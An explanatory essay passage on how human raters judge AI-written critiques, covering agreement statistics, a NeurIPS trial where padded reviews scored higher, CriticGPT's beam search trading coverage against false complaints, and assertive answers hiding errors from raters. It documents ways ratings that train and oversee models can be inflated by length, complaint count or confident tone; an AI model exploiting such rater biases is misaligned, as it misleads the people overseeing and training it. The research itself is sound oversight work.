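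Goldberg and colleagues tried to measure such differences. They looked for the rule that best predicted a rater's overall score from their scores on the four criteria, requiring only that a higher score on one criterion never lower the overall score. The best rule was off by about 0.45 points on average on the seven-point scale. For reviews of papers, the average error was 0.40 points, adjusted for the different scale.

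Separate rules for authors, reviewers, meta-reviewers and external raters predicted the scores no better than a single rule for everyone. This suggests that the way people weigh the criteria varies more within each group than between groups. Differences in weighting account for only part of the 0.45 points, though. Some raters may have chosen an overall score carelessly, and others may have considered qualities the four criteria don't cover, such as correctness.

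Such differences can grow when the question is vague. Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025), in *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models*, call "usefulness" highly ambiguous and asked their four judges to rank code reviews from best to worst instead. Ranking prevents judges from using a scale differently, but they still have to decide what makes a review the best. The data came from a website where programmers request reviews of their code, and there, too, people with different roles often made different choices. The requester could accept one answer and other users could vote, but the accepted answer had the most votes in only half of cases.

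### What disagreement does to a win rate

For some purposes it is reasonable to assume that one critique in each pair really is better, and that a rater who prefers the other has made a mistake. Agreement then gives a rough idea of accuracy, provided that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters who are each right with probability *a* will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

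$$\text{agreement} = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Setting this equal to 0.75 and solving for *a* gives:

$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.75 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.85$$

If raters agree on 75% of comparisons, as in the 2022 project, each of them is right about 85% of the time. Accuracy is higher than agreement because one rater's mistake is enough to make a pair disagree.

Independent mistakes make a good critic look less dominant than it is. Suppose that critic A's critique really is better than critic B's in 70% of comparisons. Raters will correctly prefer A in about 85% of those cases, and mistakenly prefer A in about 15% of the rest:

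$$0.70 \times 0.854 + 0.30 \times 0.146 \approx 0.64$$

The measured win rate is 64% instead of 70%, and the lead shrinks from 147 Elo points to about 101. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this, because it only makes the estimate of the 64% more precise.

Having three people judge each pair and taking the majority verdict raises accuracy to about 94% and the measured win rate to nearly 68%. For similar reasons, Saunders and colleagues used the combined judgement of five people as the correct answer in an early experiment, which tested whether critiques helped a single person choose the better of two summaries. Human-written critiques helped, but the small improvement from model-written ones was within the margin of error. The team dropped the experiment because it required too much labelling.

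### When raters make the same mistake

All of these calculations assume that raters make mistakes independently, but a quality that misleads one rater can mislead the others in the same way. Suppose that A's critique is better than B's in only 40% of comparisons, but A writes more impressively. In another 15%, every rater wrongly prefers A's critique. The raters make no other mistakes, so each is still right 85% of the time.

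| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater is right | 85% | 85% |
| Two raters agree | 75% | 100% |
| A majority of three is right | 94% | 85% |
| Measured win rate for A (true rate 40%) | 43% | 55% |

When raters make independent mistakes, they disagree fairly often but still identify B as the better critic. If they all make the same mistake, they agree perfectly and choose the wrong critic, and adding raters doesn't help because the new raters make that mistake too.

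Agreement sets only an upper limit on accuracy unless we assume something about how raters' mistakes are related. When two raters disagree about a matter of fact, one of them is wrong. In the data from Kim and colleagues, scientists disagreed about correctness 129 times among 1,816 verdicts, so at least 7% of the verdicts were wrong, assuming that every complaint either meets the form's definition of "Correct" or doesn't. There is no similar way to count the mistakes on which both scientists agreed.

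Many contractors who agreed that a ChatGPT answer was "flawless" likely did so because they had overlooked the same flaws. McAleese and colleagues studied ratings of ordinary ChatGPT answers, most of which weren't code. When a second contractor rated answers that the first had called "flawless", the second rating was substantially lower only 6% of the time. When CriticGPT reported a problem in a "flawless" answer, contractors who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers with a reported problem, and some critiques may have persuaded contractors of a flaw that didn't exist.

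Saunders and colleagues suggest that critiques could help people agree about an answer by pointing out problems that some of them had missed. But critiques can also raise agreement by spreading an error. If ten raters all read the same convincing but false complaint, they may all mark down a good answer. McAleese and colleagues similarly warn that critics may introduce new, consistent biases into the ratings and so make training worse. Random mistakes do less damage than consistent ones because a model trained on enough ratings can average them out.

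It is often hard to tell why raters agree. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists agreed about the evidence in 94.3% of AI-written complaints and 83.9% of human-written ones. The models had instructions to support each complaint with quotations and comment on each quotation. This may have made the evidence easier to assess, or it may have made any complaint look well supported.

Heumüller and Ortmeier faced the same difficulty. Their judges ranked ChatGPT's reviews significantly higher than human-written ones, including the accepted answers. Among the human reviews, the judges tended to favour those that the website's users had accepted or voted for, which Heumüller and Ortmeier take as evidence that the rankings are valid. But they acknowledge that ChatGPT's reviews had more polished grammar and wording, and that the judges may have been unable to ignore style, although they were told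 to. If website users and judges both like polished writing, their choices will match whether or not the polished reviews are more accurate.

The reliability figures for the NeurIPS ratings have the same limitation. In the model, "quality" is whatever makes different raters give a review similar scores, so it includes any bias they share. In the conference's own experiment, padding a review raised its score by about half a point on average. If it did so for every rater, the model would count that half point as quality. Averaging five ratings instead of one would reduce the noise but not remove the half point.

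## Do raters give longer critiques higher marks?

Ordinary ratings can't show whether people reward length for its own sake, because a longer critique usually says more. Authors at CVPR 2012, a computer vision conference, gave slightly higher helpfulness marks to longer reviews of their papers. Goldberg and colleagues, who cite this result, note that the longer reviews may have been better.

A simple model of a rating shows the difficulty:

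$$\text{rating} = a \times \text{content} + b \times \text{length} + \text{noise}$$

Here *a* is the value raters place on each unit of useful content, and *b* is the value they place on each word that adds no content. If each extra word in a collection of critiques brings *c* more units of useful content on average, then ratings rise by *b* + *ac* per word. A correlation between length and rating reflects only this total, so it can be positive even when *b* is zero, because longer critiques contain more useful content.

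Researchers can also make the opposite error and miss a real preference for length. If the longest critiques come mostly from people who ramble, *c* is negative and can cancel out that preference. Ratings would then show no correlation with length, even though every rater favored longer critiques. To measure *b* on its own, researchers have to change a critique's length without changing its content.

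### Ten reviews in two lengths

Goldberg and colleagues chose ten papers at NeurIPS 2022, picked one human-written review of each at random, and wrote a longer version by hand. They padded the reviews by opening sections with a sentence that restated the heading, repeating the summary further down, copying in material from the paper's abstract, and spelling out in prose the answers that the reviewer had already given to multiple-choice questions. The originals averaged 268 words and the padded versions 755.

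One of the original critiques includes the complaint that the paper's experiments cover too few rival methods. The padded version keeps the wording of the complaint but introduces it as "the third and final con that I will point out" and mentions it again in a closing paragraph, without adding any information.

The 458 raters had worked on other papers at the conference, 334 as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers. Each rater rated one review and was randomly assigned its original or padded version. About 23 people rated each version of each review. They had access to the paper but didn't know the experiment was about length.

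The originals got an average overall score of 3.73 out of 7, and the padded versions got 4.29. The difference of 0.56 points is about 0.75 standard deviations of review quality in the noise model described earlier, which would lift an average review above roughly three quarters of all reviews.

The main statistic in the trial is called tau (τ). It is the chance that a randomly chosen rating of a padded review is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the original, with ties counted as half:

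$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in which the padded version scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Goldberg and colleagues found that raters tended to score padded reviews higher than the originals. They paired each rating of a padded review with each rating of an original review of the same paper, then pooled the pairs across papers. The padded version's share of wins, τ, counting ties as half, was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69), compared with the 0.5 expected if padding had no effect. For example, if three people give an original review 3, 4 and 5, and three others give the padded version 4, 4 and 6, the padded version wins five of the nine possible pairs and ties two, so τ is 6/9, or 0.67.

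For comparison, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. The NeurIPS figure comes from a different procedure, in which raters never chose between two versions. Still, padding alone can produce an advantage of that size.

Padding also raised the scores on all four specific criteria, and each increase remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests:

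| Question | τ | Increase in mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 7) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Coverage (−2 to 2) | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness (−2 to 2) | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Substantiation (−2 to 2) | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Understanding (−2 to 2) | 0.57 | 0.25 |

### Why did padding work?

The form may partly explain the large effect on coverage. Raters had to decide whether the review commented adequately on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. In the two examples that Goldberg and colleagues print, the original reviewers had rated these in separate boxes, and the padded versions repeated the ratings in sentences. A rater who took the question literally could reasonably have decided that the padded review covered more.

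The form may also have influenced the overall score. It gives "a short and dismissive review" as an example of the lowest level, which could suggest to raters that shortness is itself a fault.

The increases for substantiation and constructiveness are harder to explain this way, because the padding contained no new evidence or advice. It did make the reviews sound gentler, with phrases such as "in my opinion", which may have raised the constructiveness scores because the guidance on constructiveness mentions politeness. Raters may also have formed a good general impression and let it influence every answer.

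Some raters may have skimmed. A long review full of a paper's technical terms looks knowledgeable, and a hurried reader may not notice that the terms come straight from the abstract. But a rater who read every word could still have taken the length as a sign of effort. That is often a sensible guess. Goldberg and colleagues cite an analysis by Maddi and Miotti (2023) in which published articles that had received longer reviews later collected more citations. The guess is much less reliable for text from a language model, where another 500 words take almost no effort.

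The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A follow-up could time the raters, or ask them to list the criticisms before giving a score. If people who rated the padded version listed no more criticisms than those who rated the unpadded one but still gave higher marks, they would not have mistaken the padding for extra criticisms.

Senior reviewers were not clearly less influenced by length. Padding raised the meta-reviewers' scores by 0.39 points and the ordinary reviewers' by 0.58, but the values of τ were close (0.61 and 0.65) and their confidence intervals overlap.

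### How far does the result extend?

The raters were volunteers whose scores had no consequences, and they might have read more carefully if an award had depended on them. They also had not reviewed the papers themselves, and someone who knew a paper well might have noticed the filler sooner.

Ten reviews are a small sample. The team calculated the confidence interval by resampling the raters while keeping the same ten reviews, so it accounts for chance differences in who took part but not in which reviews were chosen. The trial also tested only one amount of padding, which nearly tripled the length. It can't show whether 10% more words would matter, or whether raters would lose patience with even more padding.

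Finally, people wrote both the reviews and the padding. A language model is more likely to pad with plausible elaboration than with repeated headings, and the elaboration may be harder to recognise as padding. But raters who see several critiques side by side, as CriticGPT's raters did, are more likely to notice when the longest one contains no more substance than the others.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in the working review process of ICML 2026, another machine learning conference. For a subset of papers, random assignment determined whether reviewers had to avoid language models or could use them to understand papers and polish their own writing. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the area chairs who oversaw the process rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Length explained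 part of the difference in ratings.

The padding trial can be used to roughly estimate the size of that part. Padding added a little over a tenth of a point per 100 words. In a 450-word review, 6% is about 27 words, which would add about 0.03 points. This is only rough because the scales differ. The ICML experiment also didn't keep content fixed, and the extra words may have made some reviews clearer.

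### How much longer are model-written critiques?

A preference for length matters more if models write much longer critiques than people do. In one part of the CriticGPT training data, model-written critiques averaged 310 tokens (words or parts of words) and human-written ones 126, or roughly 230 and 95 English words. The model-written critiques were about 2.5 times as long, close to the ratio in the padding trial.

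However, many of the human texts in that comparison were probably not full code reviews. The totals McAleese and colleagues report imply about 21,900 model critiques and 7,300 human ones, or three to one. That ratio matches the main training task, in which a contractor rated three model critiques and a fourth made from the contractor's own notes on the planted bugs. Those notes didn't need to be long, so the averages can't show how much longer CriticGPT's critiques were in the comparisons it won 62.8% of the time.

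Contractors who reviewed code without help made fewer comments than the models, and McAleese and colleagues consider this the main reason the contractors caught fewer bugs. Some of the models' extra length was therefore useful. Longer critiques were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to contain nitpicks and false complaints, so length and content changed together.

The CriticGPT project's instructions and rating form also discouraged wordiness. Before a search step lengthened its critiques, the trained critic was more concise than ChatGPT, yet contractors clearly preferred its critiques of code with planted bugs. They had good reason to, since it also missed fewer of those bugs. At least in this setting, any preference for length was too weak to outweigh the difference in content.

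How much longer model-written reviews of research papers are than human ones depends heavily on what the model is asked to write. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that reviews submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, averaged 507 words when classified as fully AI-generated and 424 when written by people, with or without AI help. The study's own AI agent, which was told to follow a detailed format, averaged 1,341 words.

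The review form also affects length. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), every model tested wrote substantially longer reviews than people did, but the models wrote much less for the journal *Nature Communications* than for ICLR. Human reviewers wrote slightly more for the journal (550 words, against 454 for ICLR). The models probably wrote more for ICLR because its form has separate sections, which they filled in at length. Changing a critic's template could therefore give it an advantage with raters or take one away.

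### Experts whose scores did not follow length

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues, 2026), which compared 71 human experts with six language models as judges of written responses. The models' scores correlated with response length and variety of vocabulary, while the experts' scores did not.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), the experts rated clinical responses, some written by people and some by AI, rather than critiques. A specialist may be able to tell directly whether a clinical response is right. To judge a critique, the specialist must also understand the work under review and check whether the alleged flaw exists, which leaves more room for guessing from appearances.

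Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues also paired responses with the wrong questions. Long responses kept their high scores from the AI judges, while short ones did not. This is good evidence that the models rewarded length itself. The human experts' scores did not correlate with length. That could hide a bias if the longer responses were worse, but it still counts against the idea that people always give longer text higher marks.

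*PARIKSHA* (2024), an older study of ordinary model answers in several languages, found that both human and AI judges chose the longer of two answers slightly more often than chance. People did so slightly more than the AI judges. The preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. *PARIKSHA* suggests that the longest answers may have contained gibberish, because the models of the time were weak in some of the languages. If so, people favored longer answers less when the extra text was bad enough.

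### Feedback on students' work

Feedback on a student's answer is closer to a critique, since it has to identify what is wrong with the work. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, designed a form for rating feedback on short answers in introductory programming. Raters use it to check specific things, such as whether the feedback identifies a flaw and whether it avoids giving away the answer. A short comment can do both, and extra words make it easier to reveal too much, so a form like this may limit how much a preference for length affects the ratings.

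Chen and colleagues also describe a small study by Wan and Chen (2024), in which four student researchers compared 16 pairs of comments on answers to a physics question. In each pair, a person wrote one comment and GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, wrote the other. The students rated the two kinds equally correct but found the model's comments more helpful. The human comments tended to be shorter, which may explain the difference. But 16 pairs are too few to tell whether the students favored length or the model's comments were actually more helpful, for example because they explained the error more fully.

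How students use feedback is a separate question from how people rate it. *It's Complicated* (2026) studied AI-generated feedback in a live programming course. With each additional 205 characters (about 35 words), the odds that a student's next submission was correct were roughly half as high. Students who received longer feedback also needed more attempts and took longer to resubmit. The length may not have caused these results, since programs with more serious problems probably need longer explanations. But the study shows that students don't necessarily correct their work sooner when feedback is longer.

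### Adding filler and removing content

A better test would make critiques shorter as well as longer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses this design to study AI judges. Some pairs contrast an answer with a version that has extra filler, and others contrast an answer with a version that has lost some of its content. The combination can separate three kinds of rater that a correlation would confuse:

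| What the rater values | Original or padded? | Original or cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | padded | original |
| Content | original, or no preference | original |
| Brevity | original | cut |

The models differed widely on the pairs with filler. On a measure where positive values mean a preference for the longer text, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 still rewarded more complete answers.

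Other studies of AI judges also disagree. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight, while *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 across all its judges. The first figure is a correlation, and part of the gain may come from real detail in the longer answers. All of these results come from models and can't substitute for human ratings.

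Goldberg and colleagues used human raters only in the half of their design that added padding. A trial that also removed a valid complaint from some critiques would show whether people who reward filler notice the omission.

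## Do raters reward critiques that list more complaints?

A critic can also lengthen a critique by adding complaints instead of filler. The padding trial added words without changing the complaints. There seems to be no experiment that changes only the number of complaints and asks people to rate the result. Such an experiment would be hard to design, because an added complaint can be true or false, and serious or trivial, and a sensible rater would treat these differently. The available evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing critics that differ not only in how much they complain but also in other ways.

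### More claims catch more bugs

Throughout the CriticGPT project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a bug. A longer list of problems is more likely to include any particular one, but it is also more likely to include a nitpick or a false complaint. Similarly, models that reported more non-existent bugs also caught more real ones.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a program has one serious bug, and that each claim a critic makes has a 15% chance of naming it and a 25% chance of being false. The other 60% of claims are true but concern something else. If the claims are independent, the chances for a critique with *n* claims are:

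$$P(\text{bug caught}) = 1 - 0.85^n \qquad P(\text{at least one false complaint}) = 1 - 0.75^n$$

| Claims | Catches the bug | At least one false complaint | Average number of false complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 28% | 44% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 48% | 68% | 1 |
| 6 | 62% | 82% | 1.5 |
| 12 | 86% | 97% | 3 |

Going from two claims to six more than doubles the chance of catching the bug, but it also raises the chance of at least one false complaint from 44% to 82%, even though a quarter of the claims are false at every length. A real critic would probably make a larger share of false claims as the list grew, since it would tend to list the most likely problems first.

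Researchers usually describe this trade-off using recall, the share of real flaws a critic finds, and precision, the share of its claims that are true. In the example, precision stays at 75% while recall rises.

Recent models still make many unfounded objections. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on code that describes computer hardware, found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared prompts that asked only for a verdict on a program with prompts that also asked for explanations and fixes. With the longer prompts, the share of correct programs that models rejected rose by about five percentage points, while the share of faulty programs they accepted hardly changed. Both studies measured the models' verdicts, not how people rate critiques.

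### How a form can favour quantity

On the CriticGPT form, five false complaints count the same as one. In the example, the first claim raises the chance of catching the bug by 15 percentage points and the chance of a recorded false complaint by 25. By the sixth claim, the chance of catching the bug rises more, by about 7 points compared with 6. The twelfth claim adds 2.5 points to the chance of catching the bug and 1 point to the chance of a recorded false complaint.

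But each of these claims adds the same average of 0.25 false complaints for the reader to check. A team that compared critics on these two measures alone would increasingly favor long lists, because a critique that already contains one false complaint can add more without scoring any worse.

Comprehensiveness pushes in the same direction, since an extra complaint can only make it less likely that the critique missed a severe problem.

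Contractors can also see the benefits of a long list more easily than its drawbacks. A contractor who has a description of the planted bug can quickly check whether a critique mentions it, but has to investigate the code to discover that another complaint is false. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to verify obscure claims. If a critique already contains four false complaints, a contractor who notices a fifth can mark the critique down for it only on the questions about conciseness and overall quality.

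### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues developed Force Sampling Beam Search to choose how many problems a critique reports without retraining the critic. The procedure builds critiques one comment at a time. It relies on the format of CriticGPT's critiques, in which each comment follows a highlight, a passage quoted from the reviewed work.

1. The software inserts the symbols that open a highlight, which forces the critic to quote a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
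2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software removes the marker that ends each critique, along with any final paragraph that has no highlight, and opens a new highlight. The critic writes four continuations of each critique, eight in total.
4. The software repeats the selection and extension until it has completed four rounds. These produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
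5. It then picks the critique with the highest value of the following sum from all the rounds:

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of highlights}$$

The number *λ* is how much each comment adds to a critique's total score. Suppose three candidates have two, four and six comments, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1. If *λ* is zero, the shortest critique wins. If *λ* is 0.2, the totals are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.3, so the critique with four comments wins. If *λ* is 0.4, they are 1.8, 2.3 and 2.5, so the longest wins. A long critique still needs a reasonable reward model score, so the software can't simply pick the longest list.

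The team tried four settings, which gave CriticGPT's critiques an average of two, three, four or five highlights. Most of the published CriticGPT results use the four-highlight setting. The equivalent settings for ChatGPT gave four to seven highlights, because CriticGPT tended to write shorter lists.

That tendency is some evidence against a simple preference for more complaints. Training rewarded the critic for critiques that contractors were likely to rank highly. Before the search step, the critic made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could also miss more problems. If contractors had favoured long lists regardless of content, training should have made the lists longer. However, the result may reflect the contractors' instructions, which discouraged long lists, more than their own preferences.

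### People, models and teams on the curve

For each setting of the search, McAleese and colleagues measured the rate of comprehensive critiques and the rate of spurious claims, meaning nitpicks and false complaints. On code with naturally occurring errors, the two rates rose together. Applying the search to ChatGPT also made its critiques more comprehensive, but none of its settings were as precise as CriticGPT's more cautious ones.

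Contractors working alone made far fewer spurious claims than any of the models, but their critiques were less comprehensive. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as comprehensive as those from CriticGPT alone, and their rate of spurious claims fell between those of the contractors alone and the model alone. No setting of the search achieved the same coverage as these teams with so few spurious claims.

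This is probably because of how contractors used CriticGPT's help. They started with a model-written critique and commonly kept some comments unchanged and deleted others. They rewrote comments or added new ones less often. Most of the coverage therefore came from the model, and the contractors removed some of its bad suggestions.

McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which point on the curve is best for people rating a model's answers. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings with each setting and train a model on each set, which was too expensive.

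Trębacz and colleagues later argued that the right balance depends on what the critic is for. Automatic checks used to train a coding model can be oversensitive, because the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible. But developers may stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Users can instruct the team's own reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many findings as possible, or something in between. In practice it often leaves no comments, and it comments on only 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent.

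Their formula for the value of a finding also gives a rule for when to add another complaint. Rearranging it shows that a complaint is worth including if its chance of being correct, *p*, satisfies:

$$p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}$$

With the invented figures used earlier (*S* = 10 hours saved, *V* = 0.5 hours of checking and *F* = 2 hours lost to a false alarm), the threshold for a serious bug is 2.5/12, or about 21%, so a complaint can be worth raising even if it is probably wrong. For a quibble that saves six minutes, the threshold is 2.5/2.1, or 119%, so it isn't worth raising even if it is certainly true. Raters who give higher marks to a longer list may therefore be right if the added complaints are plausible warnings about serious bugs, but not if they are nitpicks.

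### Which differences did raters follow?

Three comparisons from the CriticGPT project, all on naturally occurring errors, show what contractors preferred when critics differed in both coverage and spurious claims:

| Preferred critiques | Rejected critiques | Share of comparisons won | Coverage of the preferred critiques | Spurious claims in the preferred critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | Contractors | 62.8% | higher | many more |
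| Contractors with CriticGPT | Contractors | 60.4% | higher | more |
| CriticGPT | ChatGPT | 62.7% | higher | fewer |

In all three cases, contractors preferred the critic with better coverage. That critic made more spurious claims in two cases and fewer in the third, so the number of spurious claims doesn't predict their choices in the same way. OpenAI attributes CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT partly to its having fewer nitpicks and false complaints, so contractors apparently cared about these to some extent.

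But the raters may not have cared much about spurious claims. The teams had roughly the same coverage as CriticGPT and made fewer spurious claims, yet they beat the unaided contractors by no more than CriticGPT did. This may be chance. The raters may also have overlooked many of the false complaints, or the teams may have edited out some other advantage of CriticGPT's critiques.

### What are the extra complaints?

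Whether raters should reward a longer list depends on what it adds. In the 2022 project, Saunders and colleagues had the writers of deliberately flawed summaries judge other people's complaints about those summaries. Labellers with help from the critic made an average of 0.96 valid complaints per summary, compared with 0.62 for labellers working alone. But the writers rejected a similar share of complaints in both groups, so rejected complaints must also have risen, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. This resembles the invented example, in which a critic makes more mistakes simply by saying more.

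Minor complaints increased the most, but complaints about major and critical flaws increased too. By category, complaints about omissions increased the most, while complaints about inaccuracies rose modestly. The added complaints seem to have lowered labellers' opinions of the reviewed work. Labellers with help rated model-written summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, while labellers without help rated them 5.6. Some of this drop may have been justified, because labellers with help also found more major and critical flaws.

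Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, examined the extra complaints more closely. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, to review 179 code changes that people had already reviewed. It suggested about 2.4 times as many improvements as the human reviewers did, but it fully matched only 10% of the human comments. The researchers then took a sample of the model's comments that no human reviewer had made. They felt able to assess 269 of them:

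| Category | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 | 43% |
| Not meaningful | 68 | 25% |
| Generic | 86 | 32% |

One meaningful comment identified a bug that the human reviewers had missed. The program was supposed to shorten a list of failed website domains, but it overwrote a separate list of renewed domains with the result. In a comment that was not meaningful, the model warned that two new log messages would duplicate each other, although the program could never produce both at once. Most of the generic comments asked the developers to double-check something or suggested that further changes might be needed.

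These categories don't correspond exactly to true and false, since a comment can be accurate but irrelevant to the change. The researchers also judged the comments themselves, though they didn't work on the software and sometimes found it hard to tell whether a comment mattered. The developers might have judged some comments differently.

When Crupi and colleagues gave the model much more of the surrounding code, it complained less, but its complaints were less often meaningful. It raised no issues with 56% of the changes, up from 4%. Among the comments it still added, the share that were meaningful fell to 31%, and the share that were not meaningful rose to 48%. It also matched fewer of the human reviewers' comments.

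Models differ widely in how many complaints they make, and not all of them list more than people do. In *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviews of research papers, GPT-5 listed an average of 2.9 times as many weaknesses per paper as the human reviewer (median 2.2). A model called OpenReviewer had a median ratio of exactly one.

Longer lists don't always lower precision either. Kim and colleagues had an AI judge apply their three questions about correctness, severity and evidence to reviews by newer models. When they increased GPT-5.4's limit from five items to fifteen, it listed an average of 7.4 items per paper instead of 3.6. The longer lists included 42.3% of the fully positive complaints that human reviewers had made, up from 26.6%, and around 95% of the model's own items were still fully positive.

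Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. In a reviewing tool with no limit, it listed 18.6 items per paper, of which 57.6% were fully positive. In Kim and colleagues' system, which had a limit of five, it listed 4.7 items, of which 71.5% were fully positive. The longer lists covered only slightly more of the human reviewers' complaints (41.0% versus 39.0%). The tools differed in other ways, and the AI judge could have biases of its own. Still, how much asking for more complaints lowers the share that are fully positive seems to depend on the model and the system around it.

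### Good items and good reviews

A critic with a high share of good complaints can still be rated below one with a longer list. This may have happened in the main study by Kim and colleagues, where GPT-5.2 had a larger share of fully positive items than the top-rated human reviewers (60.0% against 48.2%) but matched or exceeded them overall in only 48.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 38.7% to 58.5%).

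One possible explanation is breadth, because the five-item limit applied only to the models. Dividing the published totals by the number of times scientists assessed each kind of review gives a rough picture of an average review:

| Items per review | GPT-5.2 | Top-rated human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 4.1 | 10.4 |
| Fully positive | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Correct but only marginally significant | 0.9 | 3.0 |
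| Correct but not significant | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Not correct | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The typical human review had more good items than GPT-5.2's and hardly more incorrect ones, but it also had far more minor points. A scientist who mainly wanted useful comments could reasonably prefer the human review, and one who disliked sorting through minor points to find them could prefer GPT-5.2's.

The scientists' choices between human reviewers fit this explanation. The reviews they rated lowest averaged 7.6 items, of which 2.2 were fully positive, so the top-rated reviewers wrote more complaints and more good ones. But 94% of the top-rated reviewers' items were correct, compared with 86% for the lowest-rated, so the scientists may have preferred the top-rated reviews for their breadth, their accuracy, or both.

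The number of good points in a review doesn't fully explain how the scientists judged it. Claude Opus 4.5 received 260 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259, so the two models should have done about equally well if the scientists had simply counted good points. Yet they said that Claude matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer in less than a third of cases. Claude had more incorrect items than GPT-5.2 (73, compared with 58), which may have counted against it.

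The choice of opponent also made the whole-review comparison harder for the models. Scientists picked the top-rated human reviewer by overall quality, then compared that reviewer with the AI models by the same standard. If a paper had three human reviews and one from GPT-5.2, all equally good, and the scientist's impressions differed only by chance, GPT-5.2 would be the favourite in a quarter of cases. Ties would raise the share in which it matched or exceeded the best human review. Seen this way, 48.6% is a strong result, and it conflicts less with the item ratings than it first appears to.

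The scientists' written comments suggest other reasons why a review with good items might make a poor overall impression. Of 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews, 46 were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, 24 were about reviews that were vague, verbose or unclear about what the authors should do, and another 28 were about the three AI reviewers repeating one another. Repetition would make a review seem less valuable to someone reading all three, even if every item in it was correct.

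## Do raters notice when a confident or alarming critique is wrong?

A false complaint hurts a critic's rating only if the rater notices that it is false. Some false complaints are easy to catch. For example, a rater who can run a program can see that it doesn't crash. Others take an hour to refute, and a rater without that much time may go by how confident the complaint sounds or how serious it makes the flaw seem. Most research on confident wording is about ordinary answers, and most research on harshness is about reviews written by people, so both apply to model-written critiques only indirectly.

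### Confident wording

The clearest evidence on confidence comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which studied answers rather than critiques. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. They wrote some answers under a hidden instruction to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if they didn't know the topic, others under a hidden instruction to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if they knew it very well, and others without any instruction about tone.

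One group of crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and a second group scored their overall quality. The first group's instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate how many errors there really were, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. These are the shares of answers with a factual error:

| Tone of the answer | Reported by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
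|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported less than a third as many in them. Even if every answer they flagged was wrong, they caught fewer than 10% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with at most 57% of those in cautious answers. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented the request.

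The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. But that doesn't explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in them. By contrast, crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in answers full of technical terms as in answers written for a child.

The researchers knew what they were testing when they looked for errors, and their percentages are based on small samples. If the 300 answers were spread evenly over the five instructions (including two about complexity), each percentage comes from about 60 answers and no more than about 15 errors. The crowdworkers probably spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in each pair of answers, since they earned £0.60 per pair and typically made over £13 an hour. Raters with more time might be less easily swayed.

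Hosking and colleagues also found that assertive answers got higher scores for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), though better answers may seem more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. An error can therefore have little effect on the score either because raters miss it or because they notice it and give it little weight.

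Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with critiques, although it would be easy. Researchers could show half of the raters "This loop will crash on an empty list" and the other half "This loop might crash if the list is empty," which makes nearly the same claim. The effect might be smaller than for answers, because a critique points to a specific place where the rater can look. It might also be larger, because raters who don't understand the code can't check the claim and have little to judge it by except its wording.

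### Do harsh critics seem more intelligent?

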